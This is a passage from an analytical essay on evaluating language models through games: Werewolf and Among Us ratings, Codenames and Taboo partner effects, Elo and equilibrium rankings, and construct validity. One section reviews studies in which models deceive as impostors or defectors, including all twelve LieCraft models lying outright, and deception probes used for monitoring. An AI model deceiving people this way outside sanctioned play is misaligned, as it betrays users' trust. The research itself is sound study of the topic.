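| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | 6 | −0.36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 47 | −1.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 18 | −1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 13 | −3.67 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19 | −5.23 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 27 | −5.28 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −95 | −6.78 |

These numbers clearly don't measure a single skill of "strategy". Claude Opus 4.5 is near the bottom in chess but close to GPT-5.2 in Werewolf, and Grok 4 is good at poker but poor at Werewolf. Performance in Werewolf also varies by role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did particularly badly as the seer, who has to share secret knowledge without attracting suspicion.

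Google's models came first in a contest that Google runs. The scores come from wins and losses, and the transcripts are public, so there is little room for favouritism in the scoring. The rules are a slightly bigger worry, because the team adjusted them using games in which Gemini 3 Pro played all eight parts. This could have suited the game to Gemini's style.

It is also hard to tell from wins who fooled whom. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues measured how often players voted for the right target, but found hardly any difference between models. Players tend to agree on a target during the discussion, so a vote mostly reflects the group's opinion, and a player who has identified a werewolf may vote for someone else to avoid attention. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) therefore measures what observing models believe about the accuser and the accused just before and just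 after each accusation. This measures the effect of a particular statement more directly than the game's final result does.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) points out that ratings from games played only between models can't show how well the models deceive compared with people. It therefore has a model read transcripts of Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf, from games played by people and games played by models, and compares how accurately that model identifies the culprits in each set.

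### TextArena and Among Us

TextArena is a broader collection of competitive text games from Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research and IBM. An undated IBM Research article, *Can LLMs learn social skills by playing games?*, describes more than two dozen games on the site, most of them puzzles, card games and board games that require logic, strategy or negotiation. Volunteers were adding conversational games, including Diplomacy, in which players form and break alliances, and one based on the elevator pitch. When the article was written, 216 models had played more than 100,000 games and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in first place, so the ranking dates from 2025. The ranking is hard to interpret because a model could rise by getting better at card games without improving at persuasion.

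Studies of deception usually use a single game. In *Among Us*, crewmates move around a spaceship doing small tasks, while impostors pretend to do the same and kill crewmates when nobody is looking. When someone finds a body, the survivors meet, talk and vote on whom to eject. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 text-based games between 18 models, with five crewmates and two impostors in each. They gave the models only the rules, without examples or advice on how to deceive. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much better impostors than the others but not much better crewmates. The researchers conclude that progress in AI has improved deception more than its detection. A 2023 study of *Hoodwinked*, a simpler game, also found an advantage for more advanced models, which were the more effective killers in 18 of 24 comparisons.

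The conclusion depends on whether winning as an impostor measures deception. An impostor also needs to choose its victims and timing well. In this version, impostors also win if time runs out, so a slow crew can lose to an impostor that never lies.

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analyzed the players' language. They ran 1,100 games, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors, with Llama 3.2 in every role. A Gemini model sorted deceptive statements into three types. Falsification is a false claim, such as an invented alibi. Concealment leaves out something relevant. Equivocation is vague talk that misleads without being strictly false, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." On a sample of 50 statements, Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time, more often than the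 two coders agreed with each other.

Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive statements, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. Gemini could not classify the rest. None of the three types predicted who won. The number of impostors mattered a great deal, and crews did better when they ejected players, but the amount of talk made almost no difference.

Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages plain falsehoods and leaves vagueness as the low-risk alternative. That is plausible, but Llama 3.2 is weak by current standards, and a weak model may be vague because it has lost track of where it was. They also found more equivocation in games with more ejections and interpret this as a response to social pressure, but those games also have more meetings and therefore more talk of every kind. The safest conclusion is that counts of misleading statements and wins measure different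 things. *Among Us* also allows deception without words, such as pretending to work at a console, and *Lies We Can See* (2026) presents a Minecraft version built to study it.

### Does lying in a game reveal a tendency to lie?

In Werewolf, the rules allow werewolves to lie about their role, and they need to do so to play well. A model that lies well as a werewolf therefore shows that it can deceive and that it follows its prompt. Lying in this role gives no reason to think the model would deceive people outside the game.

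The results from *Among Us* fit this view. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had another model rate each player's statements and found that crewmates almost never lied. The same models played both roles, so the lying depended on the role. A model with a general tendency to lie would probably lie at least sometimes as a crewmate, but this is a weak test because honesty usually helps crewmates win.

In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) tried to separate willingness to deceive from skill at deceiving by letting players choose their side. Five players go on a mission, and each secretly chooses to cooperate or to defect, which means sabotaging the mission while pretending to help. Defectors can plausibly deny sabotage, because even five perfect cooperators would, through bad luck, play enough harmful cards to look like saboteurs about 9% of the time. All 12 models in the study were willing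 to defect, hide their intentions and lie outright.

This is better evidence of willingness than behavior in an assigned role, but the scoring weakens it. Olson and colleagues set the rewards so that, in their simplified calculation, a lone defector can expect to score 3 to 10 points more than a cooperator, to make up for the greater risk. Since the players' aim is to get the most points, a model that defects may just be following its instructions competently. A refusal to defect despite the points would have been more revealing.

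Olson and colleagues also address what game scholars call the "magic circle", the idea that people playing a game suspend their normal social rules. A model that recognises a game may do the same, so the researchers wrote ten versions with identical rules but different stories. In one, the players are fantasy adventurers. In others, they allocate hospital care, approve insurance claims or bring up children. If a model betrayed its fellow adventurers but refused to cheat patients, that would suggest it treats games differently from real life. The stories can't fully remove the effect, however, because every version still explains the rules, the cards and the points, so a model that cheats patients for points may well understand that the patients aren't real.

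To learn about a model's disposition, researchers would have to compare its behaviour in play with its behaviour outside any game, in a situation where lying would help it but nobody has told it to win. None of these studies does this. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso come closest, but they compare internal activity instead of behaviour. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, using text in which prompts told it to pretend to be honest or dishonest, and then applied the classifiers to *Among Us*. Given one deceptive and one non-deceptive output from the game, the best classifier ranked the deceptive one as more suspicious about 99% of the time.

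Deception in the game and dishonesty elsewhere therefore share some feature of the model's activity, though it may not be an intention to deceive. Nearly all the deceptive outputs came from impostors, so the classifier may partly have detected the role. Its training examples were also a kind of role-play, so the overlap may come from playing a dishonest character. The result is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show that a model that plays the impostor well is likely to lie to its users.

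A model's ability to deceive matters even if its disposition to deceive is unknown. Anyone can prompt a model to play a deceptive role, and a fraudster would do so with real victims. If a model acquired a motive to deceive, its skill would determine how much harm it could do and how hard it would be to catch. Kelly makes the related argument that Werewolf is a safe place to test how well a model can manipulate others and detect attempts to manipulate it.

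This argument for using the games to warn of dangerous skills works better for high scores than for low ones. A model that deceives skilled opponents in Werewolf can clearly deceive, but one that does badly may have misunderstood the voting rules or chosen its victims poorly, and might still be able to mislead one trusting person in an ordinary conversation. It is also hard to decide what counts as a skilled lie. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a November study of Werewolf dialogue in Chinese, takes its candidate signs of deception from earlier research and warns that this research does not validate them as measures of deception by language models.

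## How the choice of partner changes the result

A Taboo score depends on both players, so researchers who want to learn about one player have to vary the other. They can choose from four kinds of partner.

| Arrangement | Who fills the other role | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | A copy of the same model | How well the model does in both roles together | Copies may share habits that other partners lack |
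| Cross-play | A different model | Whether the model can work with others, or beat them | The result depends on which other models take part |
| Fixed partner | The same program or model for everyone | How models compare in a single role | The partner may suit some models better than others |
| Human partner | A person | Whether the model's play works with people | Slow, costly and hard to repeat |

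clembench's main ranking uses self-play, which is by far the cheapest way to compare many models. Ten models need ten self-play runs, but pairing each of them with every other model in both roles takes another 90.

### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as Taboo partners

In 2023, Chalamalasetti and colleagues also paired GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, to see whether a stronger model could make up for a weaker partner. Each pair played the same 59 instances of Taboo. The last four columns count episodes, and one can work them out from the percentages and average scores that the researchers give for each group of words. (For GPT-4 with itself, two combinations fit the averages.)

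| Describer | Guesser | Played (%) | Quality | Quality × share played | Right on first guess | Right later | Lost | Aborted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 69.49 | 71.95 | 50.0 | 29 | 1 | 11 | 18 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 69.49 | 62.60 | 43.5 | 23 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 66.10 | 93.59 | 61.9 | 36 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 94.92 | 76.19 | 72.3 | 38 or 39 | 10 or 9 | 8 | 3 |

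The pair in which GPT-4 describes to GPT-3.5 has the best quality score by a wide margin, but it completed only 39 episodes. If aborted episodes count as zero, GPT-4 paired with itself scores higher, 72.3 to 61.9.

The reversal arises because the average leaves out aborted episodes. GPT-3.5 guessed the word from GPT-4's opening clue almost as often as GPT-4 did. When it missed, the episode was aborted 20 times out of 23, so most of the difficult words didn't count. When GPT-4 was the guesser and missed the first clue, play usually continued, and the later successes and losses lowered the average. The score of 93.59 is therefore not evidence that GPT-4 communicates better with GPT-3.5 than with itself.

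Chalamalasetti and colleagues attribute the aborted episodes to GPT-3.5, because every pair that includes it completes about two thirds of its episodes. This explanation is convincing when GPT-3.5 describes, because eighteen episodes ended early whichever model was guessing, with the same number in each group of words. The researchers had set the models to always choose the likeliest token, so GPT-3.5's opening clues should have been nearly identical for both guessers, and many of those clues probably broke a rule.

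It is less convincing when GPT-3.5 guesses. GPT-4's opening clues should also have been the same for both partners, and they could have ended at most three episodes. In the other 17, either GPT-3.5 gave its guess in the wrong form or GPT-4 broke a rule in a later clue. But GPT-3.5 caused no more aborts than GPT-4 when guessing from GPT-3.5's clues, so it would be odd for it to cause so many when guessing from GPT-4's. We would need the logs of those episodes to tell which happened, because the totals aren't enough.

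GPT-4 was the better describer with either guesser. When GPT-3.5 guessed, GPT-4's clues led to 37 wins and GPT-3.5's to 30. When GPT-4 guessed, the totals were 48 and 29. The effect of changing the guesser depended on the describer. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the guesser led to 11 more wins when GPT-4 described, but one fewer when GPT-3.5 described.

The reference game gives a cleaner comparison because all four pairs completed all 40 episodes. GPT-3.5 picked the right grid 22 times from its own descriptions and 19 times from GPT-4's. GPT-4 picked the right one 23 times from GPT-3.5's descriptions and 30 times from its own. GPT-4's descriptions may have been better but taken more skill to understand, or GPT-4 may have understood them because it would have described the grids the same way. Pairing GPT-4 with an equally capable model from another company would help distinguish these explanations.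 Claude would have been a good choice because it scored higher than GPT-4 in this game when each played with itself.

In some games the partner hardly matters. In the version of Wordle with a critic, GPT-4's quality score was 46.67 with GPT-3.5 as critic and 49.11 with a copy of itself as critic, while GPT-3.5 scored below 14 with either critic.

### Do copies understand each other too easily?

The Taboo results suggest that a model may understand its own clues better than another model does. From GPT-3.5's opening clues, GPT-3.5 guessed the word on its first try 29 times and GPT-4 only 23 times, although GPT-4 is the stronger model. From GPT-4's opening clues, GPT-4 did better by two or three words. With 59 instances, both differences could easily be chance.

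A larger test used the word game Codenames. The board has 25 words, and only the codemaster knows which belong to the team. The codemaster gives a one-word clue and a number, such as "pebble, 2", and the guesser picks the words that seem to fit. Picking the "assassin" word loses the game. In *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models*, Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval (2024) tested 16 pairings of language models. In four, a model played with a copy of itself, and in the other 12 it played with a different model. They also tested older programs that represent each word as a list of numbers, based on the words it tends to occur with, and treat words with similar numbers as related. One program uses a set of these lists called GloVe, another uses a set called Word2Vec, and a third combines both.

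The table shows the average number of turns a team needed, counting a loss as 25, so lower is better. Each pairing played 100 games, and the rows for mixed pairs average over both role assignments.

| Team | Average score | Games lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe with itself | 5.24 | 0 |
| Word2Vec with itself | 6.81 | 0 |
| GloVe with Word2Vec | 12.28 | 23 |
| GloVe with the combined program | 5.64 | 0.5 |
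| Four language models, each with itself | 10.54 | 15 |
| The same four in mixed pairs | 10.92 | 16.7 |

A ranking based on self-play would put GloVe first, ahead of every language model in the study, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which averaged 8.41 with itself. But GloVe loses almost a quarter of its games with Word2Vec. It does well with the combined program, which shares its numbers, so the result depends on how similar the partners are. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of "Perry" as a clue for "Mexico" and "berry", which an identical program understands easily but most people wouldn't. *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy* (2024), one of several papers on this dependence on similar partners, reviews earlier Codenames programs and identifies uncertainty about the partner as a major unsolved problem. *Adapting to Teammates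 in a Cooperative Language Game* (2024) makes use of the dependence by treating success at Codenames as a measure of how compatible two players' models of language are.

The language models did only slightly worse in mixed pairs. Scores vary so much from game to game that a gap of 0.4 turns could be due to chance, so these models evidently don't rely on a private code as the older programs do. However, the test can't detect habits that all four models share, and they probably learned from similar web text. In one game, o1-preview gave the clue "Hogwarts" for "school", "spell" and "lion", and its copy found all three. Most other language models would probably find them too, but a person who had never read *Harry Potter* would not.

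A smaller test with the card game Hanabi supports the same conclusion. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to help one another with a limited number of hints. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one copy of Grok 3 Mini in teams otherwise made up of o4-mini. Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points with copies of itself, o4-mini averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. Older programs that had learned Hanabi by reinforcement learning did much worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves.

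*CORE* (2025) found that conversations in self-play, where a model talks with a copy of itself, were more symmetrical than those between different models and generally used a less varied vocabulary. This suggests that copies share habits, but a narrow vocabulary doesn't by itself make a team more successful.

Self-play can also overstate how cooperative a model is. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 16 models and found that most cooperated no more with other models than with copies of themselves, and often less. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models cooperated every time with copies of themselves and with one another, but defected when they met a small model that defected. This needn't be habit, since defecting is the sensible reply to a partner that always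 defects, but someone who had seen only the self-play results would have expected them to cooperate.

### Giving every model the same partner

A fixed partner removes one source of variation. In clembench's version of Wordle, a simple program supplies the letter feedback, so the score depends only on the guesser. In chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had models play Stockfish at several strengths to relate the models' ratings to an outside scale.

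A scripted opponent can also expose weaknesses that other language models wouldn't exploit. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tests models as hider or seeker against programs that reason about the other player at set levels. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did worse than the 3-billion-parameter version in both roles against a program that models how its opponent learns (−13.0 versus −4.9 as seeker, and −16.1 versus −11.1 as hider). The larger model may have played more regularly, which would make it easier to predict, but the scores alone don't show this.

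A script can't easily play Taboo, because the guesser has to understand whatever the describer writes. The fixed partner would have to be a language model, and the choice of model would affect the comparison. In the 2023 results, GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 as a describer by seven wins if GPT-3.5 is the fixed guesser and by 19 if GPT-4 is. A company may also withdraw the fixed model, and later results would then not be comparable with earlier ones.

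### Ranking models that compete

Self-play can't rank models in a competitive game, because one copy's win is the other's loss. Each side's win rate reflects both how well the model plays that side and how much the rules favour it. *SocialGym* (2026) reports self-play results for ten models in games with secret roles. In one of them, Chameleon, the smaller side won at least 90% of the time with every model, a result that reflects the game more than the models' abilities.

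A model's results depend on which models it plays against. In SocialGym's tournament, GPT-5 mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves against other models, but only 37% when GPT-5 mini also played the villagers. In Game Arena, it came last of eight in Werewolf. The two projects use different rules, but the difference in opponents probably matters more. SocialGym's models include several small ones, the smallest with 1.7 billion parameters, while Game Arena's were among the strongest of early 2026.

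The Elo system, which comes from chess, takes the strength of opponents into account. Each player has a rating, and the gap between two ratings gives the expected result:

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A's new rating = A's old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. Suppose A has 1600 points, B has 1400 and K is 32. A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.24, or about 8 points, and B loses the same number. If B wins, about 24 points pass from A to B. TextArena uses a related system, TrueSkill, which also tracks how uncertain each rating is and moves new players' ratings faster. For chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues fit all the ratings at once to the full set of results, so the order of the games doesn't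 affect them.

These methods assume that a single number can describe each player's strength. Suppose A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70% and C beats A in 70%. No set of ratings can put A above B, B above C and C above A. If each pair plays equally often, Elo gives all three the same rating and wrongly predicts an even match for every pair.

The ranking then depends on which models enter. If a second copy of C joins, B wins 70% of its games against each copy of C and 30% against A, for an average of 57%. A averages 43%, and each copy of C averages 50% if the two copies split their games evenly. B now leads and A is last, although none of the models plays any differently.

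Real results can also contradict a single ranking even when the models don't beat one another in a circle. In Game Arena's poker contest, GPT-5 mini lost far more money than any other model, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro.

Many apparent circles arise by chance. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found none in their full set of 31,472 Werewolf games, but random samples of 1,000 games contained about two on average. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* ranks seven models at Werewolf from ten matches per pair, with separate ratings for the werewolf and villager roles. Separate ratings are a good idea, but ten matches are very few. A model that wins 60% of the time in the long run has a 37% chance of winning five or fewer of the ten.

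A rating also can't show whether a player won through good play or because the other side made illegal moves. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* therefore models premature endings separately from wins, draws and losses. It uses about 38,000 TextArena matches, some with human players.

### The equilibrium rating for Werewolf

Game Arena's official Werewolf ranking uses a different method, based on work by Liu, Gemp and colleagues in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). They object that Elo measures average performance, so whatever is most common in the data counts most. In their simulation, developers who kept adding the model with the highest Elo rating ended up with models that specialised in the skill most common among the test prompts.

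The method treats the evaluation itself as a game with three players. One picks a role, such as seer, and the other two each pick a model. If v is a model's share of wins in that role, the payoffs are

first model player: v(first model, role) − v(second model, role)

second model player: the same amount with the opposite sign

role player: the size of the difference, whichever model is ahead

The role player therefore looks for roles that separate the models, and the model players look for models that do well in those roles. A program then finds an equilibrium, which assigns a probability to each combination of a role and two models. At equilibrium, no player can expect to gain by switching from the choice drawn for it. Many equilibria may exist, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use the one that spreads the probabilities most widely. A model's rating is its average result against the opponents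 and roles drawn from this equilibrium.

Suppose model X wins 50% of its games as a werewolf and 61% as a doctor, while model Y wins 30% and 60%. Averaged over the two roles, Y trails by 10.5 points. If the equilibrium compares Y with X as a werewolf three quarters of the time and as a doctor the rest, Y's rating is 0.75 × (−20) + 0.25 × (−1), or about −15. These probabilities are invented, and the real calculation also gives less weight to gaps that rest on noisy data. Strong models make up most of the equilibrium, so a model that performs about as well as they do has a rating near zero, which is why Gemini 3 Pro leads with a rating of only 0.10.

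Such ratings can also solve the problem of the extra copy of C. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) explains that Nash averaging, an earlier method of this kind, gives the other players the same ratings however many duplicates enter. But Liu and colleagues warn that choosing the most spread-out equilibrium by the ordinary measure of spread loses this protection, because two copies of a model get twice the weight of one. They devised another measure to prevent this. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues mention only the ordinary measure, "maximum entropy", so duplicates may still affect their ratings.

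Elo and two methods from voting theory ranked the eight models in the same order as the equilibrium rating. But the equilibrium rating separated the leading models more clearly. Under Elo, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 were only two points apart.

Werewolf is also a team game, so a good player can lose because of its teammates. To allow for this, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared teams that differed in a single member. Replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro helped in every role, while the benefit of adding Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended on the role and on the model it replaced. Comparing whole pairs of models as teams was inconclusive because 48% of the possible comparisons were missing from the data.

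### Playing with people

Playing with a human is the best way to check for habits that language models share. Stephenson and colleagues report a similar problem with older Codenames programs, whose clues often made no sense to human guessers even when another program of the same kind understood them. They also describe a 2020 study in which people preferred to play with an agent based on GPT-2, an early language model.

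Playing with people also tests whether the describer notices how its partner uses language and adjusts. Two copies of a model start with the same vocabulary, but a person may not know a word, may take a clue in an unexpected sense, or may develop a shorthand over several rounds, as the participants in Krauss and Weinheimer's experiments did.

People can play clembench's games with a model through slurk, a program that runs dialogue experiments in a chat window and works on an ordinary computer. Schlangen and colleagues present this mainly as a way to get a feel for a model's behaviour, which they call "vibe-checking". They add that slurk has handled larger experiments with paid participants recruited online, so proper measurements are also possible.

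Testing models with human partners would take far more work than self-play. A researcher needs nearly 400 episodes per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. At two minutes per episode, that is about 13 hours of play for each model. Nobody can play the same Taboo instance twice, because they would remember the word, so the study needs many participants or many instances. Players also improve with practice and differ in vocabulary, so each model should get a similar mix of people and an equal share of early and late games. Even then, another group of people might give somewhat different results.

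One practical compromise is to rank all the models by self-play and have people play with five or six of them on a smaller set of instances. If those models rank differently with human partners, the self-play ranking is a poor guide to how well models communicate with people.

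## Whether the scores measure the abilities they are named for

A model could keep the same rank with every partner, including people, even if its scores measured something other than the ability they are named for. Hakimov and colleagues group Taboo, Codenames and Wordle under "lexical and world knowledge", and this group has the lowest average score of their five, 39.1. But a Wordle player who knows every five-letter word still has to combine the letter feedback from several guesses, and most of the open-weight models do this badly. Part of the low average therefore probably reflects difficulty combining feedback, which the label doesn't mention, rather than a small vocabulary.

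Psychologists discuss this problem under the name of construct validity. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or language understanding, and a test has construct validity if it really measures the construct its designers had in mind. Schlangen describes three kinds of evidence for this:

- Face validity means that the test looks right. Answering questions about a text looks like a test of understanding it, and counting how often the letter "o" occurs in it does not.
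- Ecological validity means that the test resembles the situations in which people ordinarily use the ability. A game about booking a trip has more of it than Wordle.
- Convergent validity means that different tests of the same construct agree. If the drawing game and the reference game both measure how well a model describes pictures, they should rank models in a similar order.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) also lists discriminant validity, meaning that a test's scores do not correlate with scores on tests of unrelated abilities, and criterion validity, meaning that the scores agree with an outcome that matters outside the test, such as success in a job.

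Beyer and colleagues criticize most other game frameworks for stopping at face validity, because their designers declare a game challenging without saying which part of the construct it tests. Clembench is meant to improve on this by starting from a theory of what language understanding consists of.

### Schlangen's model of language understanding

The theory comes from *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do* (Schlangen, 2023), which divides what a speaker needs to know into five parts.

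| Body of knowledge | What it covers | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Language | How words and sentences express meanings | Knowing which tool "torx" refers to |
| World | General facts and concepts | In "I couldn't put the coat into the suitcase because it was too small", knowing that "it" is the suitcase |
| Situation | What is around the speakers, or in the scene they describe | In "Put the poster up on the wall", finding the poster, the wall and perhaps some tape |
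| Discourse | What the speakers have said so far | Asked whether John is coming to the party, someone says "No, he's busy", and the listener works out who "he" is |
| Agents | What each person believes, wants and intends | Offered coffee, someone says "It's late", which means yes or no depending on whether they want to stay awake |

Knowledge of language and the world changes slowly, while the other three parts change throughout a conversation. Four processes keep them current. In incremental processing, a listener updates them while the other person is still speaking. In conversational grounding, speakers establish what they both take as understood, for example by nodding or asking for clarification. Incremental learning adds new words, facts and shared shorthand, such as "the martini" in Krauss and Weinheimer's experiments. Multimodal grounding connects words with gestures and visible objects.

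Schlangen then links features of a game to parts of this model. Reference games mainly test the players' knowledge of the situation, negotiation games their knowledge of each other, and teaching games their ability to learn. Smaller choices matter too. If one player only asks and the other only answers, they have less to coordinate. If the players can't see each other, they have to put more into words. If they play repeated rounds, they can develop a shorthand.

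Private/Shared illustrates these links. Suppose the travel agent asks which means of transport the customer prefers, and the customer answers "Train". The customer needs knowledge of language and the world to see that the agent wants a type of transport and that a train is one. The one-word reply also depends on the discourse, because it makes sense only as an answer to the question before it. The game master then asks the customer whether the agent knows how they wish to travel. To answer "yes", the customer must have kept a record of what the agent knows and updated it after saying "Train". This update is a simple form of conversational grounding. Chalamalasetti and colleagues say that the game is meant specifically to test keeping and updating this record. They chose Taboo because describing a concept draws on the connection between knowledge of language and knowledge of the world.

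The same exercise shows how much the game leaves untested. The players exchange complete messages, so they never have to process half a sentence. The travel agent is a script that accepts every answer, so they never have to clear up a misunderstanding. The game also doesn't require them to look at anything or learn a new word.

This is a stronger argument for validity than most benchmarks offer, but it describes what the task would require of a person. A model can look back at the transcript instead of keeping a separate record of what the agent knows. Schlangen predicts that something like the five bodies of knowledge will turn up inside any system that understands language in this sense, and he notes that the prediction could prove false. He suggests testing it by looking in a model's internal activity for the information that a game supposedly requires. Brielen Madureira and Schlangen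 tried this in 2022 with older dialogue models, checking whether a model that "overheard" a conversation represented what its speakers had already established. Until someone does the same for models playing Private/Shared, the link between the game and the ability rests on analysis of the game's design.

### Does a toy world remove what makes understanding hard?

John Haugeland's objection to SHRDLU, the 1972 program that talked about toy blocks, applies to this whole approach. He wrote in 1985 that SHRDLU did well because its world was "stripped of anything that could ever require genuine wit or understanding". He contrasted this with the way physicists ignore friction. A real wheel differs from a frictionless one by a small amount, and physicists know where the difference lies. But nobody can list in advance everything that might matter in an everyday situation. Someone asked to move a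 box may need to notice that a child is asleep next door or that the box belongs to a neighbour, and nothing like this ever comes up in a world of blocks.

Schlangen accepts this as a warning and replies that designers should state what each simplification removes, then put it back one step at a time. In his rough order of difficulty, speech is harder than typing, a changing environment is harder than a fixed one, and negotiating is harder than following instructions, which is harder than picking out an object. A harder game can separate two models that do equally well at an easy one.

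The reply works for the items on the list, but it is less convincing as an answer to Haugeland's central point, that the difficulty of everyday life does not divide into separate parts. If a designer added speech, movement and a shared room to Taboo, the players would still know that only the target word, the forbidden words and the clues matter. Designers have also moved up the list slowly. The 14 games in the 2026 study by Hakimov and colleagues still consist of typed messages in fixed turns.

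However, the objection is now somewhat weaker, for a reason largely separate from Schlangen's reply. Winograd wrote SHRDLU for its blocks, so its success showed mainly that he had anticipated what people would say about them. GPT-4 wasn't built to play Taboo, so when it describes a word well, it is using knowledge it acquired elsewhere, which the narrowness of the game can't explain. This defence fails for a model that has trained on the games. A good score is still weak evidence that a model would cope with the neighbour's box. A bad score is more informative, provided the parser didn't cause it, because a model that can't keep track of five facts about a train journey is unlikely to do better with fifty.

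### Agreement with other benchmarks

Comparing scores across evaluations can supplement the analysis of a game's design. If games measure interactive ability, their scores should agree more closely with those of other interactive evaluations than with those of static ones. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings of the same models agree. It is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

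In May 2024, Beyer and colleagues compared clembench with Chatbot Arena, as LM Arena was then called. For the 30 models in both, tau was 0.65, which means the two rankings agreed on about 82% of pairs of models. They also compared clembench with HELM, a large collection of tests with reference answers, and found a tau of 0.39 for 18 models, or agreement on about 70% of pairs. They concluded that clembench comes closer to results from real interaction, although no people take part in it.

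The higher figure is less impressive than it looks. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, notes that any two benchmarks will correlate because strong models tend to do well everywhere. Model size is a large part of this. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analyzed results from a public leaderboard with a method that psychologists use to infer human abilities from test scores. The main "ability" it found appeared to be largely a proxy for the number of parameters in each model. Clembench and Chatbot Arena could likewise agree mostly because both separate large models from small ones.

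General strength should raise the correlation with HELM too, so the gap between 0.65 and 0.39 is the more interesting result. But Beyer and colleagues calculated the two figures from different sets of models, and with only 18 models in one of them, chance could explain a good part of the gap. Recalculating both from the models that all three rankings share would be an easy improvement.

### Why low agreement is ambiguous

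Beyer and colleagues read the low correlation with HELM as a sign that clembench adds something. A noisy test would also produce one. For ordinary correlation coefficients, the relationship is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

where a test's reliability is, roughly, how well its results correlate with those of a repeat, from 0 to 1. Suppose that two perfectly reliable tests measure different abilities that correlate at 0.4. The observed correlation is 0.4. Now suppose that two tests measure exactly the same ability, so that the true correlation is 1, but each has a reliability of only 0.4. The observed correlation is again 0.4. Rank correlations behave in much the same way, so a low tau can't show on its own which case one is looking at.

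Repeating a test helps show whether noise explains its low correlation with another test. The rankings from the original clembench and the 2024 rerun correlated at 0.71, only slightly higher than the correlation between clembench and Chatbot Arena. Noise in clembench is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for its 0.39 correlation with HELM.

But a test can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, because reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity (*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, 2025). A parser that always rejects the way a certain model phrases its answers will give that model a low rank every time. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a similar problem in cybersecurity. Two benchmarks test how well models rate software vulnerabilities and identify attackers, yet they rank the same ten models quite differently, with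 a tau of 0.29 for the first skill and 0.24 for the second. The benchmarks' incompatible rules for extracting and scoring answers are a more likely explanation than a new ability that only one of them detects.

### Five models in 2026

In August 2026, Hakimov and colleagues compared English clemscores with four other rankings. Their study included the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra. Readers can calculate the last column of the table from the scores listed for the study's other models.

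| Benchmark | What it tests | Tau, five models | Tau, all models with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Which replies users prefer | 0.60 | not available |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.40 | 0.71 (eight models) |
| HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) | Very difficult expert questions | 0.20 | 0.62 (seven models) |
| BrowseComp | Finding information on the web | 0.00 | 0.00 (the same five) |

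Hakimov and colleagues call the five-model figures descriptive rather than significant, but they add that the decline from 0.60 to 0.00 is what one would expect if the games measure something existing benchmarks miss.

The decline is too fragile to support this. Five models make only ten pairs, so each step down the column is a single pair changing from agreement to disagreement. If the rankings were unrelated, tau would still reach 0.60 or more about 12% of the time. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice from Perlitz and colleagues to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks, and calculates that even with 15, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 when there is no real relationship.

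The four coefficients also depend heavily on Nemotron, which comes third of the five models in the games but 91st on LMArena. Hakimov and colleagues suggest that it plays reliably but is not a model people like to chat with. That may be true, but its clemscore of 68.2 is only slightly above GLM's 65.6 and DeepSeek's 64.8. If it had scored 3.5 points lower, it would have come last, and all four coefficients would have been 0.4 higher. A fault in one of the 14 games could change its score by that much.

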